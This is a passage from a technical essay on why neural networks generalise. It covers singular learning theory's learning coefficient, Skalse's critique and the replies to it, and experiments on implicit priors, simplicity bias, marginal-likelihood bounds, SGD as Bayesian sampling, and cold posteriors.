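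$$V(t) \approx c\,t^{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{1}{t}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number, the *multiplicity*. So λ measures how fast the nearly true settings run out as the learner demands more accuracy. That such an exponent exists for every analytic $K$ follows from a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees a change of coordinates that turns $K$ into a product of powers, and λ can be read off from the powers.

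The previous section's bound of ln(1/$w$) explains why this volume controls the loss. That bound needs a truth with positive prior weight, and when parameters are continuous a single function may have none. A group of nearly true settings can take its place. The group has prior weight $V(t)$, and its members lose at most $t$ nats per observation, so

$$\text{expected total excess loss} \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{V(t)} + nt.$$

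With $t = 1/n$, the right-hand side is λ ln $n$ − ($m$ − 1) ln ln $n$ plus a constant. If the total grows like λ ln $n$, each new observation adds about λ/$n$, which is the rate in the theorem. This argument gives only an upper bound on the total, but Watanabe's much longer one shows that the leading term is exact.

Halving the tolerance multiplies $V$ by about 2^(−λ), so finding a setting twice as accurate takes about λ more bits. Daniel Murfet, first author on the 2020 paper, prefers this reading. In a comment on Skalse's post, he warns against thinking of λ as the size of a large flat region of parameter space. The region's size affects only the constant term.

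### One hidden unit

Take a network with a single hidden unit, $f(x) = a\tanh(bx)$, whose output the learner observes with Gaussian noise. The prior is uniform over the square where $a$ and $b$ both lie between −2 and 2.

Suppose the true function is zero. Then the correct settings are those with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$, which form a cross. Near the cross, $K$ is roughly proportional to $a^2b^2$, so the nearly true settings are those where $|ab|$ is smaller than some multiple of $\sqrt t$. Their area shrinks as $\sqrt t\,\ln(1/t)$, which gives λ = 1/2 and $m$ = 2.

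Now suppose the true function is tanh($x$). The only correct settings are $a = b = 1$ and $a = b = -1$, since flipping both signs leaves the function unchanged. An error in $a$ or $b$ raises $K$ quadratically, so the nearly true settings form two small ellipses whose width and height shrink as $\sqrt t$. Their area therefore shrinks as $t$, so λ = 1.

At $n$ = 1,000 the expected excess is therefore about 0.0005 nats if the truth is zero and 0.001 if it is tanh($x$). (The multiplicity term, −($m$ − 1)/($n$ ln $n$), lowers the first figure to around 0.0004.) The learner has the same parameters and prior in both cases, but it learns the zero function faster because more parameter settings come close to reproducing it.

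Any prior density that is smooth and positive at the correct settings gives the same two values, so a Gaussian of any width could replace the uniform square. Other priors can give different values. Watanabe (2022) points out in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice whose density depends on how sensitive the forecasts are to the parameters, vanishes at singularities and makes λ at least $d/2$. In the tanh example, its density near the centre of the cross is proportional to $|a||b|^3$. This reduces the prior weight on nearly true settings enough to raise λ for the zero function from 1/2 to 1, so the zero function loses its advantage.

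A truth that needs few units also tends to have a low λ in wider networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) includes an example with four hidden tanh units and eight parameters, where the truth is again tanh($x$). One unit can represent this function alone if its two parameters are right. The other three units contribute nothing when their input weights are zero, whatever their output weights are. Only five directions matter around such settings, so λ is at most 5/2. If the truth needs all four units, λ is 4.

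Experimental evidence for the same trend is weaker. Murfet and colleagues took a ReLU network (one whose units output zero for negative inputs and are linear for positive ones) with five hidden units and 21 parameters. Their estimates of λ were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 for truths that used three, four and five of the units, respectively. The estimates rise as predicted, but the total rise of 0.029 is barely larger than the standard deviation of 0.027 reported for the three-unit case. They are also surprisingly low, since a count of directions like the one above gives 8 for the five-unit truth. Murfet and colleagues conclude that $K$ is far flatter than a quadratic there. The sampling method, which used only 1,000 observations, may also have underestimated λ.

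### Skalse's objection

Skalse argues that nobody can tell how a learning machine will generalise without knowing its inductive bias, which for a Bayesian learner with parameters comes from the prior over parameters and the parameter-function map. He objects that singular learning theory abstracts away from both. This is why he makes the charge of "sleight of hand" mentioned in the first section, because a guarantee relative to the machine's implicit prior is uninformative unless that prior matches the one people have about the problems they expect to face.

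The argument also targets a chain of reasoning in popular accounts of the theory. A low λ means few effective parameters, few effective parameters mean a simple function, and simple functions generalise well. Skalse denies that a low λ has to mean a simple function, and offers a machine with 15 parameters as a counterexample:

$$f(x) = \theta_1x^4 + \theta_2\theta_3x^3 + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}$$

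If the only data point is (1, 1), the functions 1, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit it, and the constant 1 seems the most sensible guess. Skalse argues that $x^4$ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, so the machine favours the most complicated of the five. The first version of the post had the products in the opposite order, with one parameter for the constant and five for $x^4$. A commenter noticed that this machine would favour the constant, and Skalse reversed the order.

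Even the corrected version is slightly wrong about λ. If the inputs vary enough to tell the polynomials apart, $K$ behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. According to Watanabe's review, if terms have separate parameters, the λ of their sum is the sum of their λs, and the λ of their product is the smallest of their λs. Each coefficient contributes 1/2. When its true value is zero, this follows from the product rule, however many parameters are multiplied together. Otherwise, the product has to equal a fixed number, which constrains only one direction. So λ is 5/2 for every polynomial the machine can express, and only the multiplicity differs, at 11 for $x^4$ and 7 for the constant 1.

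The bias that Skalse describes is still real, and it can be seen in the prior without asymptotic theory. If every parameter is uniform between −2 and 2, the constant term, a product of five parameters, is within 0.05 of zero with probability 0.228 but within 0.05 of one with probability only 0.009. The coefficient of $x^4$, a single parameter, is within 0.05 of either value with probability 0.025. The other three coefficients must be near zero in both cases, so their probabilities cancel in the ratio. Polynomials whose coefficients are all within 0.05 of those of $x^4$ therefore have about 24 times as much prior weight as those equally close to the constant 1. Both functions fit the data point (1, 1), so conditioning on it leaves this ratio almost unchanged.

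A smaller machine illustrates the same point with λ itself. Let $f(x) = ax^4 + b^5$. If the truth is $x^4$, then $b$ should be zero, and an error in $b$ raises $K$ only as $b^{10}$. Every $b$ up to about $t^{1/10}$ therefore keeps $K$ below $t$, which contributes 1/10 to λ. The parameter $a$ contributes 1/2, so λ is 0.6. If the truth is the constant 1, $K$ grows quadratically with errors in both parameters, so λ is 1. This machine satisfies the theorem's conditions, and it learns $x^4$ faster than the constant 1.

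| Model | Truth | $d/2$ | λ | λ/$n$ at $n$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a\tanh(bx)$ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.0005 |
| $a\tanh(bx)$ | tanh($x$) | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Skalse's polynomial | any it can express | 7.5 | 5/2 | 0.0025 |
| $ax^4 + b^5$ | $x^4$ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.0006 |
| $ax^4 + b^5$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

### Three replies

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the claim that the theory abstracts away from the prior and the parameter-function map. λ depends on the truth, the prior and the map together, and *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) defines it for all three. The polynomial machine favours odd answers because its map is odd, and the theory takes that map into account. Forré also considers λ/$n$ a very satisfying result about generalisation. He compares λ to the VC dimension, a classical measure of how flexible a class of functions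 is. The VC dimension depends only on the class and gives worst-case bounds, whereas λ also depends on the truth and describes the average case. He accepts that deep learning researchers are often interested in other questions, such as how small samples or networks trained by gradient descent behave.

In his reply, Murfet separates two questions that people often conflate when discussing generalisation. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise well. The second is why neural networks, among all such models, do so on natural data. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first question, apart from open problems such as whether the large-sample limit is appropriate in practice.

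His case is easiest to see in model selection. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing models, penalises each model by ($d/2$) ln $n$ nats for its parameters, but it is valid only for regular models. For the ReLU network with 21 parameters, the penalty is 73 nats at $n$ = 1,000, and for a large network it is so big that the criterion would almost never select that network. The correct penalty for a singular model is λ ln $n$, and λ can be much smaller than $d/2$, so a model with many parameters can have a high marginal likelihood.

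Murfet says the theory does not yet have a deep explanation of why neural networks succeed with natural data. An answer would have to involve something specific to neural networks, and the existing results of that kind cover only special cases, such as small tanh networks and deep networks without nonlinearities. Nobody knows exactly what "natural" means, either. Murfet claims, however, that the theory reduces the problem to the more definite question of why λ and a few related quantities are low when neural networks are applied to natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism, and that he "could not have described it better". Murfet agreed that some accounts had left readers thinking the theory had already explained the success of neural networks.

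Jesse Hoogland, another researcher in the field, called the polynomial example pathological because its symmetries are much the same at every parameter setting, since one parameter in a product can always grow while another shrinks. Neural networks also have symmetries that exist only at some settings. For instance, a one-dimensional ReLU network computes a line with kinks. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears, and its position can then shift without changing the function. Simpler functions have more of these hidden kinks. Hoogland therefore thinks the quantity to study is λ relative to its highest value in the model class. He compares this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for an object, which is similarly relative to a choice of programming language.

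The comparison fits Skalse's polynomial, where λ is the same for every target and so favours none of them. It doesn't help with $ax^4 + b^5$, because subtracting the same maximum from both values still leaves $x^4$ with the lower one. Skalse agreed that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but said this is a fact about how those networks represent functions and isn't derived from the theory.

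### Is the guarantee circular?

Taken literally, the charge is inaccurate. The optimality theorem in the first section assumes that truths are drawn from the learner's own prior, so it guarantees nothing about any particular truth. Watanabe's theorem, however, holds for each realisable truth separately. If the true function is zero, the tanh learner's excess loss approaches 1/(2$n$) regardless of how rarely zero functions occur or what anyone believes about them. Watanabe similarly distinguishes older Bayesian statistics, in which people had to believe that their model and prior generated the data, from modern Bayesian statistics, in which the model and prior are only candidates.

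An average over the prior would be less favourable. If $a$ and $b$ are uniform on the square, the probability that either is exactly zero is zero, so a truth drawn from this prior has λ = 1 with probability 1. The lower value, λ = 1/2, applies only when the truth is the zero function, which has prior probability zero. If a fraction $p$ of the learner's real tasks have zero as their truth and the others have λ = 1, the leading term of the loss averaged over those tasks is (1 − $p$/2)/$n$. The theorem gives the loss for each kind of task, but $p$ is an empirical fact about the tasks the learner faces.

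So Skalse's demand for a match between prior and tasks still applies, in a different form. The guarantee doesn't assume that the tasks come from the prior, but its strength depends on whether the truths in those tasks have a low λ, which the theorem can't establish. Skalse answers that the parameter-function map of neural networks favours simple functions, as do real tasks and human expectations. Later sections examine those claims.

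The theorem is also a poor tool for judging whether a prior is good, because a smooth, positive prior drops out of the leading term. The learner from the previous section that estimates a single number with a prior centred μ units from the truth has λ = 1/2 whatever μ is. With μ = 30, the wrong centre adds 450 nats of loss in total. It still adds 0.045 nats on the hundredth prediction, nine times the 0.005 given by λ/$n$. The extra loss per prediction does shrink relative to λ/$n$ as $n$ grows, but a learner with limited data still incurs most of the total.

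The amount of data needed for the asymptotic results to apply depends on the true function, and nothing may indicate that there is too little. Suppose the true function is 0.01 tanh($x$) and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Then λ is 1. But the divergence between this function and the zero function is only about 0.00002 nats, so the data begin to show that the truth isn't zero only after around 50,000 observations. At $n$ = 1,000 the learner behaves much as it would if λ were 1/2. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises this objection for large networks, where the errors of the approximation at finite $n$ could grow exponentially with the number of parameters. It adds that the guarantees apply only when the singularity is exact.

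Even more data can be needed for another claim to hold, that the most singular points come to dominate the posterior. Suppose the tanh learner's true function is zero, and take $K$ as $a^2b^2$ on a square where both parameters run from −1 to 1. The most singular point is the centre of the cross, where $a$ and $b$ are both zero. A square around it with a tenth of the side length covers 1% of the area, but contains 7% of the settings with $K$ < 1/$n$ when $n$ is 1,000, 42% when $n$ is a million, and 69% when $n$ is a trillion. Skalse notes that the claim can fail altogether if $K$ isn't analytic. With min(|$a$|, |$b$|) in place of $a^2b^2$, the smaller square's share stays at about 10% however large $n$ is.

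Skalse adds that generalisation in the limit of infinite data was never mysterious, since classical theory already guarantees it for any sufficiently well-behaved learner. This undersells the theorem, which, unlike classical bounds, gives a rate (λ/$n$) that depends on the truth. Murfet considers it an empirical question whether the limit is useful, and reports that the formula has worked surprisingly well at fairly small $n$ in toy models. Nobody has settled the question for large language models.

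The theorem's other conditions also limit how far it applies to real tasks. If no parameter setting gives the true distribution, the error includes a term that more data does not remove, as well as the λ/$n$ term. Murfet and colleagues list such unrealisable truths among the open problems. Their main experiment used realisable truths, each generated by randomly initialising a network with the PyTorch library's defaults, and then fitted a network of the same architecture. Learners that averaged over the posterior of the last layer or two mostly did better than a single best setting. In one case, the error fell as about 3.1/$n$ with averaging and 5.3/$n$ without. But these truths came from the architecture's implicit prior, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether that prior suits natural data.

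### λ as a description length

Recent work also interprets λ as a measure of how far a network's description can be compressed. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) consider a sender and a receiver who share a network architecture. The sender first transmits a setting of the parameters, then the data encoded using that setting. A rougher setting takes fewer bits but makes the data longer to encode. The best compromise is a tolerance of about 1/$n$, and the code assigns shorter codewords to distributions that occupy more of the parameter space. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the message is then longer than the ideal encoding of the data by λ ln $n$ − ($m$ − 1) ln ln $n$ nats, plus a bounded term. The learner's total excess loss has the same leading terms.

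For a trained network, they derive a rougher rule. If rounding the weights may raise the loss by $\epsilon$, each weight needs about (λ/$d$) log₂(1/$\epsilon$) bits. They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At successive points in training, they estimated λ around the current weights and found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. The relationship between the two quantities was close to linear over a large part of training ($R^2$ = 0.98).

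The fit is impressive, but it is not a clean test of the rule. It leaves out some checkpoints. λ also rises during training, so anything else that rises steadily over the same period would correlate with it. The rule predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the reported fit uses the number of levels itself. The true λ of a model this large is also unknown, and Urdshals and colleagues say their estimates depend on the settings of the sampling method and probably differ from the true values.

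The description length in this work depends on the architecture that the sender and receiver share, and changing the architecture can reverse which of two functions has the shorter description. If they share $ax^4 + b^5$, then at $n$ = 1,000 the leading term of the description length is 4.1 nats for $x^4$ and 6.9 for the constant 1. With $ax^4 + b$, the leading term is 6.9 nats for both functions, and with $a^5x^4 + b$, the constant has the shorter description.

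## Neural networks whose prior can be measured and changed

For a small enough problem, an experimenter can measure a network's implicit prior by drawing random weights many times and recording which function the network computes each time. The fraction of draws that produce a given function estimates its prior probability. With the 28-setting device from the first section, about a quarter of the draws would produce 0000.

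In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured a prior in this way. They then changed the prior by adjusting a single number and compared how well the network generalised before and after.

### Counting functions

Mingard and colleagues studied a network whose inputs are strings of seven bits, so there are 128 possible inputs. A function labels each input 0 or 1 and can therefore be written as a string of 128 bits, which gives 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The network has ten layers of 40 tanh units and can express all of them. Its initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. For several values of $\sigma_w$ between 1 and 8, they drew 10⁸ random sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared.

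Even 10⁸ draws turn up only the most probable functions. The paper compares the counts with a simple rule in which the $r$th most probable function has probability 1/(88.7$r$), where 88.7 is 128 ln 2. Under that rule, the most probable function appears about 1.1 million times in 10⁸ draws and the millionth about once. The probability of any much rarer function has to be estimated by extrapolation.

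To measure complexity they use a Lempel–Ziv score, which counts the new patterns that a compression algorithm meets as it reads the 128-bit string. A repetitive string scores low. The score is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and they report that other measures give similar results. Prior probability falls roughly exponentially as the score $K$ rises:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

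where $a$ and $b$ are constants.

Earlier work had found this bias towards simple functions, but researchers could not vary it much, so they could not rule out that some other property of the networks made them generalise. In ReLU networks, for example, changing $\sigma_w$ has almost no effect on the prior. Tanh networks, however, enter a "chaotic" regime as $\sigma_w$ increases. In this regime, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias towards simple functions weakens.

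### One architecture with two priors

Mingard and colleagues trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs, using a variant of *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the error on batches of examples. They stopped when the network got all 64 labels right, then tested it on the other 64 inputs. They repeated this from 1,000 random initialisations for each target function. They also considered an unbiased learner, which picks at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data and, as the no-free-lunch argument predicts, does no better than chance.

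On simple targets, the network with $\sigma_w$ = 1 made far fewer errors than the network with $\sigma_w$ = 8. The function that the $\sigma_w$ = 1 network found most often was usually simpler than the target, while the $\sigma_w$ = 8 network tended to find functions more complex than the target. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

The $\sigma_w$ = 8 network overfits even though it also favours simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gives the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average prior probability. It still overfits because complex functions are so much more numerous. About 2ᴷ functions have complexity $K$, so their number doubles with each extra bit of complexity.

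As a rough model, suppose there are 2ᴷ functions at each complexity $K$ from 0 to 127. A *steep* prior gives each function a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, and a *shallow* prior gives it a weight proportional to 2^(−2K/3). The shallow prior also favours the simplest function over the average one, by a factor of about 10²⁵. It makes a given function of complexity 30 about 10¹⁸ times as probable as a given function of complexity 120. But there are 2⁹⁰ times as many functions at complexity 120, so together they are about a billion times as probable as those at complexity 30. Under the steep prior, the decrease in weight exactly offsets the increase in the number of functions, so each level of complexity has a probability of 1/128.

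When the learner sees 64 labels, a function unrelated to the target fits them all by chance with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. Such functions therefore keep a total weight of about 2⁻⁶⁴, while the target keeps all of its prior weight.

| Prior | Target's complexity | Target's weight | Lucky functions' weight | Target's share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 30 | 2⁻³⁷ | 2⁻⁶⁴ | almost 1 |
| Shallow | 30 | 2^(−64.6) | 2⁻⁶⁴ | about 0.4 |
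| Steep | 100 | 2⁻¹⁰⁷ | 2⁻⁶⁴ | about 10⁻¹³ |
| Shallow | 100 | 2^(−111.3) | 2⁻⁶⁴ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

With 64 labels, a learner with the steep prior can identify targets of complexity up to about 57, and one with the shallow prior only up to about 29. Neither can learn a target of complexity 100, because 64 binary labels cannot make up for a prior weight as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁷. The model leaves out functions that agree with the target on most inputs, though real networks often find one of these instead of the target.

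The measured priors have the same two shapes. When Mingard and colleagues added up the probability at each level of complexity, the totals were nearly equal across levels for $\sigma_w$ = 1, but for $\sigma_w$ = 8 the probability was heavily concentrated on complex functions.

They also tried an older remedy for overfitting, in which the learner discards any function whose complexity exceeds a cap. With 100 training inputs, all the learners did best when the cap equalled the target's complexity. As the cap rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew linearly, while the error of the $\sigma_w$ = 1 network barely changed because its prior already made the extra functions very improbable.

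### Predicting the trained network from its prior

If training behaves like Bayesian updating, the measured prior should predict which functions the trained network finds. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability about (1 − $\epsilon$)ᵐ. Mingard and colleagues therefore estimate the posterior probability of finding a function of complexity $K$ as

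$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K)\,(1-\epsilon_K)^m,$$

where $S$ is the training set and $P(K)$ is the total prior probability at that complexity. For the second factor they average over the five functions of complexity $K$ that are closest to the target. Only $P(K)$ depends on the network, and only the second factor depends on the data.

They compared this prediction with networks trained on 32, 64 and 100 examples of three targets, one simple, one intermediate and one complex. It reproduced the main trends for both values of $\sigma_w$, and using one function or 50 in place of five changed little. This is a good result for such a crude formula. (The formula treats the training inputs as independent draws, although they are all distinct. It gives a function with five wrong labels a 7.8% chance of fitting 64 examples, and the exact figure is 2.9%.)

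Changing $\sigma_w$ also changes how the network trains, which weakens the experiment as a test of simplicity bias. But the result matches the Bayesian prediction, which uses no information about training, so the change in training is less likely to explain the result.

They could repeat only part of the analysis for images, because the image problems are too large for the full Bayesian prediction. They trained networks on 1,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and 5,000 from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Raising $\sigma_w$ increased the error on both, and for MNIST they confirmed that it shifted the prior towards complex functions. Corrupting 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the simpler prior. These findings agree with the seven-bit results.

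### A bound that measures the match

The marginal likelihood $P(S)$ is the chance that a network with random weights gets every training label right. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, turn it into a guarantee. Suppose the labels are noise-free and the training set $S$ has $m$ independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, and at least 1 − γ over the choice of a function from the posterior, that function's generalisation error $\epsilon$ satisfies

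$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) < \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln m + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln\frac{1}{\gamma}}{m-1}.$$

A slightly tighter version has a short proof. A function $h$ with error $\epsilon(h)$ fits the data with probability (1 − $\epsilon(h)$)ᵐ. Take all the functions that fit, and add up their prior weights after dividing each by (1 − $\epsilon(h)$)ᵐ. Averaged over data sets, this sum is at most 1, because each division cancels the chance that the function fits. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So, except with that probability,

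$$\sum_{h \text{ fits } S} \frac{P(h)}{(1-\epsilon(h))^m} \le \frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Dividing both sides by $P(S)$ turns the prior weights into posterior weights, so the posterior average of (1 − $\epsilon(h)$)⁻ᵐ is at most 1/(δ$P(S)$). Applying the same step to a function drawn from the posterior introduces γ. Taking logarithms then gives the bound without the ln $m$ term and with $m$ in place of $m$ − 1.

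The table gives the largest error each version allows with 64 examples, taking δ and γ to be 0.05.

| Marginal likelihood | Confidence terms left out | Published bound | Tighter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁶⁴ (uniform prior) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

With so few examples, the confidence terms matter a good deal. With 10,000 examples, they would add only about 0.0015 to the right-hand side.

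Like the PAC-Bayes bounds in the first section, this bound holds for every noise-free task and any prior, so it isn't circular. Its size depends on $P(S)$, which measures how well the prior suits the task. For any 64 inputs, the probabilities that a prior gives to the 2⁶⁴ possible labellings add up to 1, so their average is 2⁻⁶⁴. A network can therefore have a marginal likelihood of 10⁻⁶ on one labelling only if it has a below-average marginal likelihood on others. The bound can be used to show that the prior matches the task once the labels are known, but it doesn't explain why the prior should favour real labellings.

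### How the bound fares on images

Nobody could measure $P(S)$ for a large image problem by drawing weights. To guarantee an error below 5% with 10,000 examples, $P(S)$ must be at least about 10⁻²²³, even without the confidence terms. Valle-Pérez and Louis instead approximate the network as infinitely wide, which makes its prior a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions with explicit formulas.

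They ran more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, varying the size of the training set. The bound stayed below 100% and was close enough to the true error to be a reasonable guide. It was higher for harder datasets and corrupted labels, and it reflected differences between architectures, such as how they pool neighbouring pixels. As the training set grew, the bound fell at roughly the same rate as the true error. They also prove that if the true error follows a power law in the number of examples, as it often does in practice, the bound is within a constant factor of the best possible for large enough training sets.

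The bound cannot account for the effects of the optimiser or the width of the network. The theorem also applies to functions drawn from the posterior, but the networks in the experiments were trained by gradient descent, and the marginal likelihoods were approximate. Valle-Pérez and Louis therefore call their results on rigour promising but not conclusive.

Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures of generalisation are fragile, and they compare the bound with measures computed from trained weights, such as the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route through the network. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. For small training sets, the path norm was near 10⁵ with one optimiser and near 0.1 with another, although the test error hardly differed. Changing the learning rate tenfold reversed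 whether the path norm rose or fell as they corrupted more labels. An older PAC-Bayes measure based on weights was steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty.

The marginal-likelihood bound ranked the three datasets correctly, followed the different slopes of their learning curves, and rose smoothly as label corruption increased. Part of this stability is automatic because the calculation doesn't involve the optimiser or the learning rate, which Zhang and Louis call both a strength and a limitation. The bound's response to the data is more informative. Ard Louis, a physicist at Oxford, co-wrote both papers and the seven-bit study, so an independent replication would strengthen the evidence considerably.

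### Does gradient descent sample from the posterior?

A Bayesian learner could in principle draw random sets of weights until one fits the data, but people train real networks with gradient descent. Guarantees for the posterior apply to these networks only if gradient descent finds roughly the same functions as this sampling would.

Two papers give theoretical reasons to expect some resemblance. Gradient descent with a constant step size first moves towards a good setting of the weights and then bounces around it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to choose the step size and other settings so that the distribution of the bouncing weights approximates a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares the noise in the gradients to heat. If the noise were equally strong in every direction and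 never changed, gradient descent would sample from the posterior at a *temperature* set by the noise, and a temperature of 1 would give the ordinary posterior. There is no reason to expect the noise in real networks to be that uniform.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the resemblance by training between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random weights, until each fitted its training set perfectly. Joar Skalse, whose criticism of singular learning theory was discussed in the previous section, is a co-author. The researchers identified the function each copy had learned by its yes-or-no answers on a small test set, so that the same function could turn up many times. They then compared how often each function appeared with its posterior probability from the infinite-width approximation.

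Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), describes one case in detail. A three-layer network learned to sort MNIST digits into two groups from 10,000 examples and was tested on 100 more. About half of the trained networks learned the same function, which misclassified one test image, and this function also had about half of the posterior probability. The average error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the posterior. The 2020 study found similar agreement for convolutional and recurrent networks, for film reviews as well as images, and for several variants of gradient descent. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the data ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the few most probable functions were the ones that training found.

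The agreement is not exact. In the thesis, Mingard summarises it as

$$\ln P_{\text{trained}}(f) \approx a \ln P_{\text{posterior}}(f) + \text{constant},$$

with $a$ usually at or slightly above 1. If $a$ = 1.2, a function with ten times the posterior probability of another turns up about 16 times as often. Training then exaggerates the preferences that the prior already had.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the seven-bit study, gives a further argument for the importance of the prior. Learners based on the infinite-width approximation never use gradient descent, yet they generalise nearly as well as trained networks. Changing the batch size can alter accuracy by up to five percentage points, which matters a great deal to engineers but is small compared with the gap between a working network and guessing. To show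 that gradient descent is what makes networks generalise, someone would have to find other training methods that fit the data equally well but generalise much worse.

### Where the resemblance fails

All these comparisons used wide networks, in which training barely moves the weights of the early layers. Mingard reports a weaker match for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The trained network and its Bayesian counterpart had nearly the same overall accuracy but made different mistakes. The Bayesian version misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, while the trained network misclassified them about 5% of the time. He concludes that the trained network had learned useful image features that the prior doesn't capture.

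An experiment in a 2024 paper by Yoonsoo Nam, Mingard and others, also included in the thesis, shows how much such *feature learning* can matter. The team trained only the last layer of a convolutional network on MNIST and left the other layers at their random initial weights. The last layer then needed a width of about 1,000 to fit the training data, whereas a width of 20 was enough when all the layers could learn.

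For a chaotic network with $\sigma_w$ = 5 on MNIST, a function drawn from the posterior misclassifies 41% of test images on average, but the trained network misclassifies only about 10%. Training therefore does not sample from the posterior here. A Bayesian learner averages over the whole posterior instead of using a single draw, and Mingard finds that this average also misclassifies about 10% of images, because the errors of individual functions largely cancel. Gradient descent thus comes closer to the full Bayesian learner than sampling would.

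This also complicates the seven-bit result, in which training could not overcome the bad prior of the $\sigma_w$ = 8 network. On other problems, a chaotic prior may be less harmful than the error of its typical function suggests.

The infinite-width approximation cannot represent feature learning, which Mingard, Rees and colleagues expect to matter on large datasets. They also suspect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that training adds to the prior. The evidence that the initial prior explains generalisation is therefore strongest for wide networks on small tasks.

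### Cold posteriors

Sampling from the posterior of a network of ordinary width gave less encouraging results. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that Bayesian networks predicted worse than networks trained in the usual way, unless they altered the posterior to

$$(\text{prior} \times \text{likelihood})^{1/T}$$

with a temperature $T$ below 1. This *cold posterior* concentrates on the weights that the ordinary posterior already favours. It works in the opposite direction to the repair in the section on simple learners, where a learning rate $\eta$ below 1 weakened the effect of the data.

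If the prior and the likelihood were both right, the optimality theorem would rule this out on average over tasks. So either at least one of them is wrong, or the sampling is inaccurate, or the tasks people test are unusual.

Part of the benefit of a cold posterior could come from using a better prior on the weights. Raising a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\sigma_w$ to the power 1/$T$ gives another Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_w\sqrt{T}$. At $T$ = 1/4, a learner that started with $\sigma_w$ = 2 is in effect using $\sigma_w$ = 1. The seven-bit experiment showed that such a change can matter a lot for tanh networks.

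Others attribute the cold posterior effect to the likelihood. Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, notes that the makers of image datasets often keep an image only if several people agree on its label. Suppose three people independently label an image, each choosing "cat" with probability 0.8 and "dog" otherwise. If all three agree, the label is "cat" with probability 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or 0.985. A likelihood that treats the label as one person's opinion gives the data too little weight, and a lower temperature partly corrects this.

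Data augmentation, which often means training on shifted or mirrored copies of each image, causes a related problem. Ten such copies of a photograph contain more information than one photograph but less than ten separate ones, and the standard likelihood doesn't specify how much weight to give them. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used a far more accurate and computationally intensive sampling method. They found little evidence of a cold posterior effect without augmentation, and concluded that augmentation was largely responsible for the effect.

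If the Gaussian prior causes the effect, the implicit prior of ordinary networks suits image problems less well than it could. But if the effect comes from curation or augmentation, the learner's model of its labels is wrong, and the effect is not evidence against its prior over functions. Izmailov and colleagues' result supports the second explanation for the networks they tested.

The cold posterior also resembles what Mingard found for trained networks, where a value of $a$ above 1 means that training draws functions from something like a posterior at temperature $1/a$. But the two effects are not the same, because the cold posterior sharpens a distribution over weights, while Mingard's effect sharpens a distribution over functions.

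### Is a Zipf-shaped prior necessary?

The rule that the $r$th most probable function has a probability proportional to 1/$r$ is an example of *Zipf's law*, which is best known from word frequencies. Mingard's thesis reports the same pattern in fully connected, convolutional, residual, transformer and graph networks. With 20 inputs there are only about a million possible labellings, so 10⁸ draws can cover nearly all of them, and the law held almost to the end of the ranking. With 100 inputs he could measure only the most probable functions, but their probabilities were the size expected if the law held for the whole ranking.

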